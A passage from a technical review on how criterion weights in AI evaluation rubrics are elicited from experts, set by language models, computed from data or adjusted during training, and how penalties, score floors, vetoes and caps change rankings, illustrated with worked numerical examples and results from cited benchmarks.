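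Even so, 69% of participants got the same best job with all five methods, and 56% got the same complete ranking. Any two of direct rating, SMART, swing weighting and trade-offs agreed on the best job for 80% to 86% of people. Ranking followed by the centroid formula requires no numbers from people, yet it agreed with each of these four almost as often, for 76% to 78% of people.

This agreement may not carry over to AI models. There were only three jobs, and one of them may often have been better on most criteria. With close competitors such as A and D, the choice of method can easily change which one wins. Suppose an expert values the safety improvement more than the helpfulness improvement. D wins if they value it 1.4 times as much, as was typical with swing weighting, but A wins if they value it 3.8 times as much, as was typical with the standard pairwise scale.

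Asking experts whether the final scores look right may not show which method to trust. After the internet experiment, participants rated how well each method's results reflected their opinions, on a scale from 1 (best) to 5. Every method's average rating was between 2.4 and 2.8.

### Weights that are too close together

Several of these methods tend to produce weights that are nearly equal. Psychologists call this equalizing bias, and Jacobi and Hobbs's model predicts it.

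*Equalizing bias in eliciting attribute weights in multiattribute decision-making* (Rezaei, Arab and Mehregan, 2021) reports an experiment in which 146 university students used five methods to weight criteria for choosing public transport. Point allocation, SMART and swing weighting showed more equalizing bias than pairwise comparison and the best-worst method. In the best-worst method, people pick the most and least important criteria, then compare the most important with each of the others, and each of the others with the least important. Arranging the criteria in a hierarchy reduced the bias with all five methods, though a hierarchy can introduce distortions of its own, as the section on dividing goals described.

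Sun and colleagues attribute the difference to the starting number. Swing weighting starts at 100 and works down, while SMART starts at 10 and works up. If people stay too close to the starting number, their weights end up closer together under both methods. The best-worst method has a starting point at each end, so the two errors may partly cancel.

Trade-off questions have no starting number, but they need a criterion to compare the others with. Sun and colleagues tested whether the choice of that criterion affects the weights by having 336 participants weight three criteria in a decision about apartments. They expected comparisons with the most important criterion to increase the weights of the most and least important criteria and reduce the weight of the middle one, and comparisons with the least important criterion to do the opposite. The choice had a significant effect on the weights,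 and using both criteria for comparison reduced that effect.

But weights that are further apart are not necessarily more accurate. The standard pairwise scale spreads weights widely partly because of the numbers it assigns to its phrases. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen describe an earlier experiment with known correct weights in which pairwise comparison was less accurate than a method similar to SMART. In another, the balanced scale brought the weights closer together and made them more accurate. Swing weighting and SMART therefore probably make weights too even, while the standard pairwise scale can make them too uneven, so a builder who switches from one to the other may replace one error with another.

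### Is there a true weight to find?

Suppose an expert's answers to a swing question imply a safety weight of 0.83, and the same expert's answers to a trade-off question imply 0.70. Perhaps the expert has a definite preference and at least one method measured it badly, or perhaps the expert had no definite preference until asked. In *Anchoring Bias in Value Function Elicitation Within Multiattribute Value Theory*, Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2025) trace the first view to an assumption behind most weighting methods, that people have stable and coherent preferences. They contrast it with the psychologist Paul Slovic's view that people construct preferences while answering.

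Some answers do look like mistakes. In the internet experiment, 35 of 373 people gave trade-off answers that implied a weight of zero for a criterion they had chosen themselves. A zero weight for salary, for example, could mean that a job with the highest possible salary and the worst career prospects is no better than a job with the worst of both. Anyone who noticed this would presumably change their answer, which makes sense only if they already care about salary. The college admissions experiment also fits this view, since methods that gave different weights predicted people's choices about equally well.

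Other differences are harder to attribute to error. Morton and Fasolo describe an experiment in which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked two groups to choose between the same two jobs, one with a shorter commute and the other with more social contact. Among people told that their current job had a very short commute but little company, 70% chose the job with the shorter commute. Among those told that their current job was sociable but far away, only 33% did. People seem to have given more weight to whatever they stood to lose, and neither group made an obvious mistake. A rubric builder might similarly get a higher safety weight from experts who have a very safe model in mind than from experts who are used to an unsafe one.

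The dispute is hard to settle by experiment because there is usually no independent record of a person's true weights. *Learning and recovering value functions* gives this as the reason for the lack of hard evidence about which methods are valid. Researchers have often compared methods with one another instead, but two methods can agree because they share a bias. Experiments with known correct weights avoid this problem, but they test whether people can report weights that somebody else has fixed. A person might do that well without having a definite exchange rate of their own between safety and helpfulness.

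Whether averaging helps depends on which view is right. If each answer is a true weight plus random error, the average of four independent answers typically has half the error of one. Averaging doesn't remove a shared bias, though, so the average of a SMART weight and a swing weight will still be too close to equal. If the question shapes the preference, there is no true weight for the average of 0.83 and 0.70 to estimate. The average also hides that the expert's two answers give different winners. A beats B at 0.83 and at the average, 0.765, but B beats A at 0.70.

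On either view, the builder should show the expert the conflict before averaging. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen recommend using more than one method and asking more questions than the calculation needs, and Borcherding and colleagues recommend careful, interactive questioning to make trade-off answers more consistent. Seeing the conflict lets the expert correct a mistake if there is a true weight, or form a considered preference if there isn't. Experts may change their answers just to make the numbers match, as some students did in the experiments on splitting bias, so it is better to show them what each weight implies for actual models than only that two numbers differ.

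### How much experts disagree with one another

Disagreement between experts adds to these differences between methods. The largest body of evidence from AI rubrics concerns marks rather than weights. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on whether an answer met a criterion. Usually two physicians judged each pairing of answer and criterion, and they disagreed on 22.5% of the 29,511 pairings.

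Differences in how strict the physicians were accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and differences between criteria accounted for 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case or on chance. The odds of disagreement more than doubled when the conversation left out relevant context or was ambiguous, but genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. The 22.5% figure doesn't measure disagreement about weights, because nobody asked these physicians how many points a criterion should be worth, and two physicians could agree on every verdict but still want very different weights.

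*Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring disagreement about weights. The researchers studied Hyperscribe, software that writes clinical notes from recorded appointments. For each of 823 cases, two clinicians each wrote a rubric independently, with their own criteria and weights. A language model then scored ten notes with each rubric, and the researchers compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones.

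Across seven versions of the software, the median tau was between 0.38 and 0.57. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.38 means that the two rubrics put 69% of pairs of notes in the same order, and a tau of 0.57 means 79%. Chance would give 50%. The judge is unlikely to be the main cause of the disagreement, because scoring the same note again with the same rubric usually gave the same score. Before the researchers used each rubric, it had also passed a test: it consistently scored the note its author liked best above the one its author liked least. Rubrics that pass this test can evidently still disagree a lot about the other notes.

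Some of the disagreement reflects how similar the notes were. The median tau was between 0.47 and 0.57 for the first four versions and fell to between 0.38 and 0.43 for the last three, when most notes scored close to the maximum. The clinicians also chose their own criteria as well as their own weights, so the results don't make clear how much the weights contributed to the disagreement.

In a cleaner test, several experts would independently weight the same criteria, and the researcher would apply each set of weights to the same marks. Any difference in the rankings could then come only from the weights. Direct evidence of this kind is scarce for AI rubrics.

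### Combining several experts' weights

The usual way to combine experts' weights is to average them. As the section on dividing goals showed, averaging may produce weights that none of the experts holds, and it can also change the winner. If one expert gives safety a weight of 0.9 and another gives it 0.5, the average is 0.7, which neither expert chose.

| | Safety weight | Model A | Model B | Model D | Winner |
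|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 0.9 | 0.942 | 0.890 | 0.936 | A |
| Expert 2 | 0.5 | 0.790 | 0.850 | 0.840 | B |
| Average | 0.7 | 0.866 | 0.870 | 0.888 | D |

D wins under the average weights, although neither expert ranks it first. This may be a good outcome, since both experts rank D second and a group might well accept it as a compromise. But a reader who sees only the average might think the experts agreed on D. If every expert's weights put one model ahead of another, though, the average weights do too, because the gap between the two models' scores under the average weights is the average of the gaps under each expert's weights.

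The type of average can also change the winner. Without D, an ordinary average gives safety a weight of 0.7, and B wins. The builder could instead take the geometric mean of the experts' weight ratios, which are 9 to 1 for the first expert and 1 to 1 for the second. That mean is the square root of 9 × 1, or 3. A ratio of 3 to 1 gives safety a weight of 0.75, and A wins. Analysts often use the geometric mean with pairwise comparisons. *Capital Markets LLM Reliability Score (CM-LRS)* (2026), a rubric for AI work in finance, includes it as an option and describes the rubric's default weights as "practitioner-informed but not empirically derived".

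That paper uses equal weights for its headline scores and argues that no plausible weights would reverse the gap between the leading models and its openly available baseline. When the gap is that large, a builder can name a winner without combining the experts' weights, because each expert's weights would give the same result.

Experts can also discuss their weights until they agree, as the bankers did, but discussion may remove real differences between them. *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems for multi-criteria decision-making* (2026) tested this with language models playing different roles in running a clinic. Discussion could erase the differences between roles or even reverse them. The paper also compared decisions based on average weights with decisions that allowed for uncertainty about the weights. They differed in 10 of 16 comparisons for outpatient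 clinics and 5 of 6 for emergency departments. Because the participants were language models, this is weak evidence about human experts, but it does show that averaging can hide uncertainty that would change the decision.

If experts disagree because they have different uses in mind, a builder can publish several sets of weights. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) has three, and the user picks the one that suits the type of task. The user should pick before seeing any scores, because someone who knows the results can choose whichever set favours a preferred model.

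## Weights chosen by a language model or computed from data

HealthBench has more than 48,000 criteria, and few rubric developers can pay experts to weight that many. Some ask a language model for the weights, and others calculate them from the marks that answers have already received. Someone still has to write the prompt or choose the formula, and that choice affects the weights, as it does when experts set them.

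### Asking for every weight at once

The quickest method is to show a language model the user's prompt and the whole rubric and ask it to give each criterion a numerical weight. Yang and colleagues call this direct weighting. They distrust it because the model has to balance all the criteria in one response, and because earlier research found that models' numerical ratings are inconsistent.

A builder can ask the model for weights several times and average the answers. This reduces random error but not a bias that every answer shares, such as a preference for whichever criterion is listed first. A builder can also ask the model only for labels and convert them to numbers with a fixed table, as Gunjal and colleagues did.

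A model may give consistent answers that differ from those of other models or people. *Learning to Judge* (Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi, 2026) had five language models write their own criteria for several kinds of text and apply them. A model's scores with and without worked examples typically agreed 70% to 90% of the time, but different models agreed less with one another. When the models used criteria written by people, their scores for summaries of biomedical papers correlated below 0.3 with human scores. The experiment did not cover weights, but it is a reason not to treat a model's consistency as a sign that it is right.

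### Comparing two criteria at a time

In October 2026 Yang and colleagues published Importance-Aware Criteria Weighting (ICW), which breaks the task into comparisons between pairs of criteria. For each pair, a language model is given the user's prompt, the full rubric and the two criteria, and picks the criterion that should carry more weight, or neither. The model is told to treat importance as scoring weight, so that an answer loses more credit for failing the more important criterion, and not to guess what the candidate answers look like.

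The order in which two items appear can affect a language model's choice, so the software presents each pair twice, once in each order. A criterion wins only if the model picks it both times. Otherwise the two count as equal.

The software then puts the results in a table called a comparison matrix. If the criterion in a row beat the criterion in a column, the entry is a fixed ratio, such as 2. If it lost, the entry is 1/2, and if they were equal, it is 1. Suppose the model decides that getting the facts right matters more than citing sources, that citing sources matters more than a polite tone, and that the facts also matter more than tone:

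| | Facts | Sources | Tone | Resulting weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.49 |
| Sources | 1/2 | 1 | 2 | 0.31 |
| Tone | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.20 |

Ideally, every entry would equal the ratio between two weights. No weights can achieve that here. If facts get twice the weight of sources, and sources twice the weight of tone, then facts should get four times the weight of tone, but the table has a 2. The method therefore looks for weights that satisfy a looser condition in every row:

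aᵢ₁w₁ + aᵢ₂w₂ + … + aᵢₘwₘ = λwᵢ

Here aᵢⱼ is the entry in row i and column j, and λ is the same number for every row. Multiplying the matrix by such a set of weights just multiplies each weight by λ. The set is called an eigenvector, and the one with the largest λ is the principal eigenvector. If the entries are perfectly consistent with one another, the ratios between the principal eigenvector's weights match them exactly, and λ equals the number of criteria, m. Otherwise, the ratios are a compromise between the inconsistent entries.

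With three criteria, a shortcut is to multiply the entries in each row, take the cube root, and divide each root by the total of all three. The roots are 1.587, 1 and 0.630, which total 3.217, so the weights are 0.493, 0.311 and 0.196. Multiplying the first row's entries by these weights and adding the results gives 0.493 + 2 × 0.311 + 2 × 0.196 = 1.507, about 3.05 times the weight of facts. The other rows give the same multiple.

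The more λ exceeds m, the less consistent the comparisons are. The consistency index is (λ − m)/(m − 1), and the consistency ratio divides this by the average index of random matrices of the same size. In the example, λ is 3.054, so the index is 0.027. Random three-by-three matrices average about 0.58, so the ratio is 0.05. If the model's comparisons had been circular, with facts rated above sources, sources above tone, and tone above facts, λ would be 3.5, the ratio would be 0.43, and all three weights would be 1/3.

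When the ratio is above a chosen threshold, the model compares every pair again with its earlier answers and reasons in view. It is instructed not to invent a preference just to remove a conflict. The software keeps the new matrix only if it is more consistent than the old one. The researchers allowed one revision in their experiments.

This method takes m(m − 1) requests per round for m criteria. Ten criteria need 90, and the average BankerToolBench rubric, with 150 criteria, would need 22,350. The fixed ratio also limits how much an essential criterion can count. With a ratio of 2, one criterion that beats two equal minor ones gets a weight of 0.5, and they get 0.25 each. In the question about the capital of France, the correct answer would therefore only tie with the wrong one that has a heading and a friendly closing. With a ratio of 3, the correct answer would get 0.6 and win. Accuracy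 changed little when Yang and colleagues raised the ratio above 2, so ties like this are probably rare in their data.

### Saaty's method and rank reversal

The matrix, the eigenvector and the consistency ratio come from the analytic hierarchy process (AHP), which the mathematician Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s. AHP is the pairwise method from the previous section, in which people rate how much more important one criterion is than another on a standard scale from 1 to 9. The eigenvector turns these ratings into weights. Saaty's rule of thumb is to accept a consistency ratio of up to 0.1.

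AHP also uses comparisons to score the options, and in its original form the options' scores on each criterion add up to 1. Because of this, adding an option, even a copy of an existing one, can reverse the order of the others. Valerie Belton and Tony Gear showed this in 1983, and the problem, which decision analysts call rank reversal, is the best-known objection to AHP.

Models A and B illustrate this, with pass rates in place of comparisons. If safety has a weight of 0.75 and these are the only two models, A gets 98/188 of the safety credit and 60/140 of the helpfulness credit, and B wins by 0.502 to 0.498. Adding model C from the rescaling example, with pass rates of 50% on safety and 70% on helpfulness, raises the totals to 238 and 210, and A wins by 0.380 to 0.379. The result changes because adding C raises the value of a point of safety from 2.2 points of helpfulness to 2.6, and A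 needs a value above 2.5 to win. When the weights are applied to raw pass rates, A wins with or without C.

Saaty and Luis Vargas replied in 1984 that such reversals can be legitimate. A new option can make a quality more or less scarce, and people sometimes change their preferences when they see more options. Saaty later offered a version that divides scores by the best option's score instead of the total. B then wins by 0.9388 to 0.9375 with or without C, because C is not the best on either criterion. Adding a model that set a new best score could still reverse the order. The scarcity argument is weak for comparing AI models, because testing C does not make A's answers safer or more useful.

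ICW avoids this problem because it uses comparisons only for the weights and leaves the marks at 0 or 1. But adding a criterion can have a similar effect. In the France example, suppose the builder adds a fourth criterion that is less important than the other three. With a ratio of 2, the weight of correctness falls from 0.50 to 0.40, while the combined weight of the heading and closing falls only from 0.50 to 0.46. The wrong answer now wins instead of tying, even though both answers meet the new criterion.

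### Giving correlated criteria less weight

Weights can also be calculated from how criteria vary together, without asking anyone how important each one is. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) estimates the correlations between marks, removes them with a transformation called whitening, and then gives the transformed marks equal weight.

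If the marks on all criteria vary by the same amount, and n of the criteria practically always get the same marks, each of those n gets about 1/√n of the weight of an independent criterion. Three such criteria together then count as about 1.7 criteria instead of three, though ideally they would count as one. In the earlier example, where three overlapping criteria rewarded the same recommendation, the more informative answer would now win by 0.54 to 0.46.

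Shen and colleagues tested three weightings on JudgeBench, a set of difficult answer pairs, with GPT-4o as the judge. Uniform weights picked the better answer 70.0% of the time, weights from a language model 72.4%, and whitened weights 73.3%. The test used 350 pairs, so the gap between the last two is about three pairs, though the order was the same with another judge and on a second, much larger collection. The criteria made far more difference than the weights. When GPT-4o used criteria it had written from the prompt alone, accuracy fell below chance, to 42.9%.

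Using correlation to set weights in safety rubrics is risky because marks on two criteria can be correlated even when the criteria reward different things. If responses that warn about risks also tend to refer emergencies to professionals, whitening could reduce the weights of both criteria, even if the builder wanted each to count in full.

### Results with the same criteria and marks

Yang and colleagues compared all these approaches on six collections of answer pairs, keeping the criteria and marks fixed. GPT-4.1 supplied the weights wherever a method needed a language model. The table gives the share of pairs in which the better answer scored higher, with half credit for ties.

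| Source of weights | RubricBench | ResearchQA | JudgeBench | RM-Bench, chat | RewardBench, hard chat | RewardBench 2, precise instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.771 | 0.583 | 0.762 | 0.740 | 0.805 | 0.720 |
| All weights at once | 0.778 | 0.589 | 0.770 | 0.731 | 0.802 | 0.723 |
| Average of repeated requests | 0.780 | 0.601 | 0.768 | 0.757 | 0.810 | 0.756 |
| Labels turned into numbers | 0.782 | 0.604 | 0.763 | 0.760 | 0.816 | 0.746 |
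| Correlated criteria reduced | 0.780 | 0.610 | 0.772 | 0.760 | 0.815 | 0.744 |
| ICW | 0.795 | 0.612 | 0.783 | 0.769 | 0.818 | 0.762 |

Direct weighting was worse than uniform weighting on the two chat collections. Averaging over repeated requests beat a single request on five of the six collections. ICW came first on all six, but its lead over the best alternative was only 0.2 to 1.3 points. On ResearchQA and the hard chat pairs, the tuning of its ratio and threshold might be enough to explain the lead.

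Most of the gain seems to come from comparing the pairs separately. When the model compared all the pairs in a single request, accuracy on JudgeBench fell to 0.758, slightly below uniform weighting. Skipping the revision lowered accuracy by at most 1.4 points.

The choice of judge mattered much more than the choice of weights. With uniform weights, accuracy on JudgeBench was 0.589 when GPT-4.1-mini did the marking and 0.802 when Gemini-3.5-Flash did. ICW added 1.8 points with GPT-4.1-mini and 2.8 with Gemini-3.5-Flash.

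Yang and colleagues also used the weights in training. A 3-billion-parameter model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for answer length, rose from 16.7% to 19.1% after training with uniform weights and to 23.5% after training with ICW. But GPT-4.1 both chose the weights and judged the final answers, so some of this gain could come from training the model to match GPT-4.1's preferences.

### What preference labels can test

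A preference label records which of two answers is better but not by how much. Many different weightings can therefore match the same label, and a label constrains the weights only if changing them would change which answer scores higher.

Weights can also predict labels well and still reflect the wrong priorities. If the people who labelled the pairs liked confident, fluent answers, weights that overvalue fluency will predict their labels well. A safety weight that is much too low will go unnoticed if few pairs compare a helpful but dangerous answer with a safe one. JudgeBench's labels reflect factual and logical correctness, a firmer standard than taste, but they can't be used to determine how much correctness should count relative to safety.

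Fitting weights directly to a target has the same limit. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* includes an experiment in which a network starts from equal weights and learns to reproduce a reference ranking. That ranking came from the benchmark's official weights, 3 for hard criteria and 1 for soft ones, so perfect training would recover a choice the benchmark's builders had already made.

Consistency also doesn't show that a model has considered the range of scores. Suppose a builder used ICW to weight safety and helpfulness across a whole benchmark, instead of yes-or-no criteria for one prompt. With a ratio of 2 and safety judged more important, safety would get a weight of 0.67 whether its scale ran from 0 to 100% or only from 90% to 98%, although the range principle requires different weights in the two cases. The consistency check would not detect this, because the consistency ratio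 is always 0 when there are only two criteria.

### Giving uncertain verdicts less weight

*Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) argues that a verdict should count for less when the judge is unsure of it. In the paper's example, a nervous applicant asks how to handle a job interview. One answer is warm and practical, and the other gives correct steps in a curt tone. The judge wrongly credits the curt answer with empathy, and it wins by 4/5 to 3/5.

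One method is to ask the judge about each criterion six times, in different wordings with the same meaning, and use the majority verdict as the mark. The size of the majority is then turned into a weight using about 2,000 earlier verdicts with known answers. For each of these, the method measures the gap between the judge's average verdict and the right answer. A new verdict's weight is roughly the share of those gaps that are at least as large as the gap between the new average and its majority verdict.

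A unanimous verdict differs by zero, so its weight is 1. A four-to-two verdict differs by a third, so if 15% of the earlier cases differed by a third or more, its weight is about 0.15. The weights for each answer are then rescaled to sum to 1. If the earlier cases are representative, the method guarantees at most a 10% chance that a verdict is correct and still gets a weight of 0.1 or less before rescaling.

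This was 1.5 to 13.4 points more accurate than uniform weighting across three judges and five collections of answer pairs. Part of the gain came from better marks, since majority verdicts with equal weights changed accuracy by −0.2 to +5.7 points. The new weights added another 1.3 to 7.7 points.

These weights differ between answers to the same prompt, so they are not exchange rates between criteria. Take a rubric with one criterion for helpfulness and one for safety, and an answer that is clearly helpful. If all six of the judge's votes fail the answer on safety, the two criteria have equal weight and it scores 0.5. If the votes are four to two for failure, safety has a weight of only 0.15, compared with 1 for helpfulness, and the answer scores 1/1.15, or 0.87. An answer therefore loses very little if its danger is subtle enough to divide the judge's votes. For a criterion where failures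 are serious, it would be better to send uncertain cases to a person than to reduce their weight.

### Weights that change during training

In training, weights are meant to help a model improve, and the most useful weights change as it learns. One approach shifts weight to the criteria the model still fails. *CompoWorld* (2026), a paper on training AI agents, makes each weight proportional to the criterion's failure rate plus a constant. If the constant is 0.1, model A, which fails 2% of prompts on safety and 40% on helpfulness, gets weights of 0.19 and 0.81. Model B gets 0.40 and 0.60. These weights may suit each model's training, but they would be poor for comparing the two, because safety counts for less in the score of model A, the safer model. In the paper's runs, the evaluation score reached about 0.75 with reweighting and 0.70 without it.

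Another approach favours criteria on which a model's answers to the same prompt differ, since the other criteria can't separate those answers. *RuACT* (2026) does this simply, multiplying each weight by 1 + 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of answers that pass. The multiplier is 1.5 when half of them pass, 1.18 when 90% do, and 1 when all or none do. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) describes two stronger versions, DIVA and POW3R. DIVA ignores the builder's weights and uses the variance of the marks plus a small constant, so a criterion that every answer passes gets almost no weight. POW3R adjusts the builder's points within limits.

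The starting weights may not matter much. In *Focal Reward*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained three models with uniform weights and with weights predicted by GPT-4o. Compared with uniform weights, the GPT-4o weights changed the average score over six benchmarks by −0.2, +0.6 and +0.9 points. Their own method multiplies each weight by roughly the square of the criterion's remaining room for improvement. Before rescaling, a criterion that is 90% satisfied keeps 1% of its weight, and one that is 50% satisfied keeps 25%. This raised the averages by 1.4 to 2.5 points over the best fixed scheme.

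Cuts that deep could make a trivial criterion outweigh a serious one. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) guards against this by sorting medical criteria into four levels of severity. It raises the weights of groups of criteria that the model fails more often than average, but limits the changes so that the levels stay in order. It also rewords criteria.

One of Fan and Yoon's experiments suggests that changing the rubric during training helped because the changes followed the model's current mistakes, not because the final weights captured what matters in medicine. A 4-billion-parameter model scored 8.8 on the accuracy part of HealthBench's hardest questions before training and 13.0 after training with the changing rubric. When they started again and used the finished rubric throughout, the model reached only 9.0. They ran each configuration once, so the exact figures could be partly luck.

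### Model-written weights for agent safety

Few experiments have compared model-written weights with fixed ones where safety is at stake. *RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) compares the two in AI agents trained to use software tools. The reward had four parts: safe choice of tools, safe inputs to those tools, a safe final response, and helpfulness. GPT-5.1 wrote the criteria for each of 2,353 training tasks.

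In one version, a language model also set the weights of the four parts for each task. In the other, each type of task had fixed weights. Helpfulness had no weight for harmful tasks, 29% of the total for legitimate but sensitive ones, and two-thirds for benign ones.

Across the three models that Loye and colleagues trained, the fixed weights gave safety scores 0.1 to 3.0 points higher than weights written for each task, and usefulness scores from 1.0 point lower to 0.8 points higher. Writing new weights for every task therefore brought no clear benefit. The comparison may slightly favor the fixed weights, since the researchers settled on them after seeing these results. It also doesn't test a model's judgment against weights carefully elicited from people, because they describe the fixed weights as heuristic.

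Removing a part of the reward altogether had larger effects. Without the part for safe responses, the safety score fell by 12.0 points. Without the part for safe tool inputs, the safety score rose by 6.2 points, but usefulness fell by 3.8. Loye and colleagues kept the part for tool inputs, so their agent was more useful but had a lower safety score than it would have had without that part. Whether that was the better choice depends on how much safety matters relative to usefulness.

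## How penalties, vetoes and trade-offs change what a weight does

Most of the rubrics described so far add up the weighted marks at the end. A good result on one criterion can then make up for a bad result on another, which is called compensatory scoring. If a rubric has enough minor criteria, good results on them can make up for any single failure, however serious.

Suppose a user describes crushing chest pain. The rubric gives 10 points for telling them to call an ambulance and 3 points for each of ten less important things, such as explaining possible causes. One answer does all ten of these but never mentions an ambulance, so a user who relied on it might die. It scores 30/40, or 0.75. Another answer tells the user to call an ambulance and does four of the less important things, but scores only 22/40, or 0.55.

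A larger weight can fix this particular rubric. If the ambulance criterion is worth 31 points, more than the other ten combined, the second answer wins by 0.70 to 0.49, and no answer that leaves out the ambulance can beat one that includes it. But the guarantee fails if someone adds an eleventh minor criterion, and two criteria can't each outweigh all the others combined.

### Penalties

Many rubrics also give negative weights to faults, but points earned on other criteria can offset these penalties. In HealthBench and PRBench, a fault lowers the numerator of the score but doesn't affect the denominator, which counts only positive points. The insulin rubric in Inspect Evals' documentation has 22 positive points, a penalty of 8 for inventing clinical information and a penalty of 2 for an overly technical explanation. An answer that meets every positive criterion but invents clinical details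 scores (22 − 8)/22, or 0.64. An answer that invents nothing but doesn't address the fear of needles or give the advice about doses scores 12/22, or 0.55.

Points earned elsewhere can offset a penalty, even for faults that rubric builders describe in the strongest terms. *PRBench* reserves penalties of 8 to 10 points for errors that make a response "fundamentally invalid, harmful, or unethical", but an answer can earn those points back by meeting one critically important criterion. In *MoReBench*, an error that makes the response "actively harmful" subtracts 3 points, and meeting one critically important criterion adds 3.

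The same penalty also has a different effect on different prompts. A 10-point penalty lowers the score by 0.25 on a prompt whose positive points total 40, but by only 0.10 on one whose positive points total 100. Within each prompt, the penalty cancels out two five-point successes. But HealthBench counts all prompts equally, so the fault lowers a model's overall score two and a half times as much on the first prompt as on the second. An expert who adds more positive criteria to a rubric therefore weakens its penalties, even if their point values stay the same.

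*PRBench* also has an alternative formula, which adds the total of all possible penalties to both the numerator and the denominator. The penalty of 10 then lowers the score by 0.20 on the first prompt and 0.09 on the second. One advantage is that "invents facts" at −10 and "does not invent facts" at +10 produce identical scores. With the usual formula, an answer that invents facts but does everything else right gets 30/40 with the first wording and 40/50 with the second. The disadvantage is that an answer gets credit for faults it avoids, so an empty answer to the first prompt scores 0.20. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used a denominator of this kind on HealthBench and got higher scores throughout, because the trained model avoided most of the faults.

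Some penalties apply to the whole answer. Longer answers tend to meet more criteria, so *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), on a medical language model, also gives scores adjusted for length. On HealthBench's hardest questions, the adjustment subtracts about 7.8 points out of 100 for every 1,000 characters beyond 2,000 and adds points to answers shorter than that. KMed-31B's answers averaged about 4,100 characters, so it lost roughly 16 points. Its adjusted score was 25.25, against 41.21 for GPT-5.6-sol and 31.97 for Claude Opus 5, and the adjustment changed its rank relative to both models.

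### What the lower limit hides

Penalties can push a score below zero, and most builders limit the result to between 0 and 1. The final score can depend on whether they limit each answer's score or only the average. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* explains that HealthBench's official method allows negative scores for individual answers and limits only the average over all answers. But the scoring code in *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* limits each answer's score separately.

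The two versions can rank models differently. Suppose one model scores 0.7 on one prompt and −0.4 on another, while a second model scores 0.3 on both. If the limit applies only to the average, the second model wins, 0.30 to 0.15. If it applies to each answer, the −0.4 becomes 0 and the first model wins, 0.35 to 0.30. With a limit on each answer, a reply that only invents clinical details gets the same score as an empty one, and further faults don't lower the score of an answer already at zero.

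*Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026) sets the limit at an intermediate level, so that no dimension can fall below zero. On some dimensions, an error subtracts half of what the criterion is worth. If such a dimension has four criteria, an answer with one success and three errors scores zero, the same as an answer that omits all four points. *Beyond Fluency* (2026), a benchmark of Saudi dialect and culture, has no lower limit, on the grounds that a wrong answer with fabrications is misleading and not just unhelpful. Omitting the limit seems right for any rubric with serious penalties. Builders who want a scale without negative scores can limit the final average instead, which hides only the differences between models whose averages are negative.

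### Vetoes

A veto sets the whole score to zero if an answer fails a particular criterion. *CARE* (2026), a training method, does this by multiplying the weighted score by the marks on its mandatory criteria, so a single 0 makes the product 0. *Bank-World* (2026), which tests AI agents on banking tasks, subtracts 1 for each failed mandatory criterion and then raises any negative result to zero. Since the weighted score is never more than 1, a penalty as large as the whole scale, combined with a lower limit of zero, has the same effect as a veto.

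A builder who uses a veto judges that nothing else in the answer can make up for the failure, and that all answers that fail are equally bad. *KWBench* (2026), a benchmark of professional work, defends the first judgment with the example of a financial model with the wrong discount rate, which does harm however well its author explains it. The second is harder to defend, because an answer that leaves out calling an ambulance is less bad than one that advises against it.

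A veto also lets a single mistake by the judge decide the result. Suppose a perfect answer faces ten mandatory criteria, and the judge wrongly fails it on each one 5% of the time, independently. The answer would average 0.95 in an equally weighted sum, but it would pass all ten vetoes only about 60% of the time. Some benchmarks make every criterion a veto. *InclusionMed* (2026) describes PhysicianBench, where a model passes a case only if it passes every checkpoint. Judges are also far from perfect. In *PRBench*, two experts' marks had an agreement of 0.59 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the best language models did about as well.

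In training, vetoes have sometimes done worse than plain sums. Huang and colleagues trained three models with a veto rule and with uniform weights, and the veto versions averaged 3.3 to 4.3 points lower across six benchmarks. A rule based on the lowest-scoring criterion did about as badly as the veto. This is weak evidence about evaluation, which only has to score a finished model fairly and doesn't have to help it learn from partial successes.

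A veto can't catch a fault that no criterion mentions. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) inserted single medical errors into otherwise unchanged answers. In 80.3% of reviews, clinical reviewers said the error could change the diagnosis or treatment. On HealthBench, the score most often stayed the same. The original answer beat the altered one 59.9% of the time, with ties counted as half, compared with 50% expected by chance. Wrong doses were among the errors the rubrics caught least often. Adding a criterion about fabricated evidence caught 90.6% of the fabrications, but the judge also frequently flagged real studies as fabricated, especially recent ones, so a veto on that criterion would have given a zero to honest answers that cited those studies.

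One way to soften a veto is to allow a single partial miss on an essential criterion, so that one slightly harsh mark doesn't by itself reduce the reward to zero. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) sets the reward to zero if an answer clearly fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two.

Another option is to cap the score of an answer that fails. If answers that don't mention the ambulance can score at most 0.5, the first answer to the chest pain question drops from 0.75 to 0.5 and loses to the second, at 0.55. But an answer that mentions the ambulance and meets only two lesser criteria scores 0.40 and still loses to the capped one. For every answer that mentions the ambulance to win, the cap must be below 0.25, the score for mentioning the ambulance alone. A cap suits a builder who thinks other merits can make up for part of a failure but not all of it.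 It doesn't change the score of a failing answer that was already below the cap, and it makes all the failing answers above the cap tie.

### Groups that count only when complete

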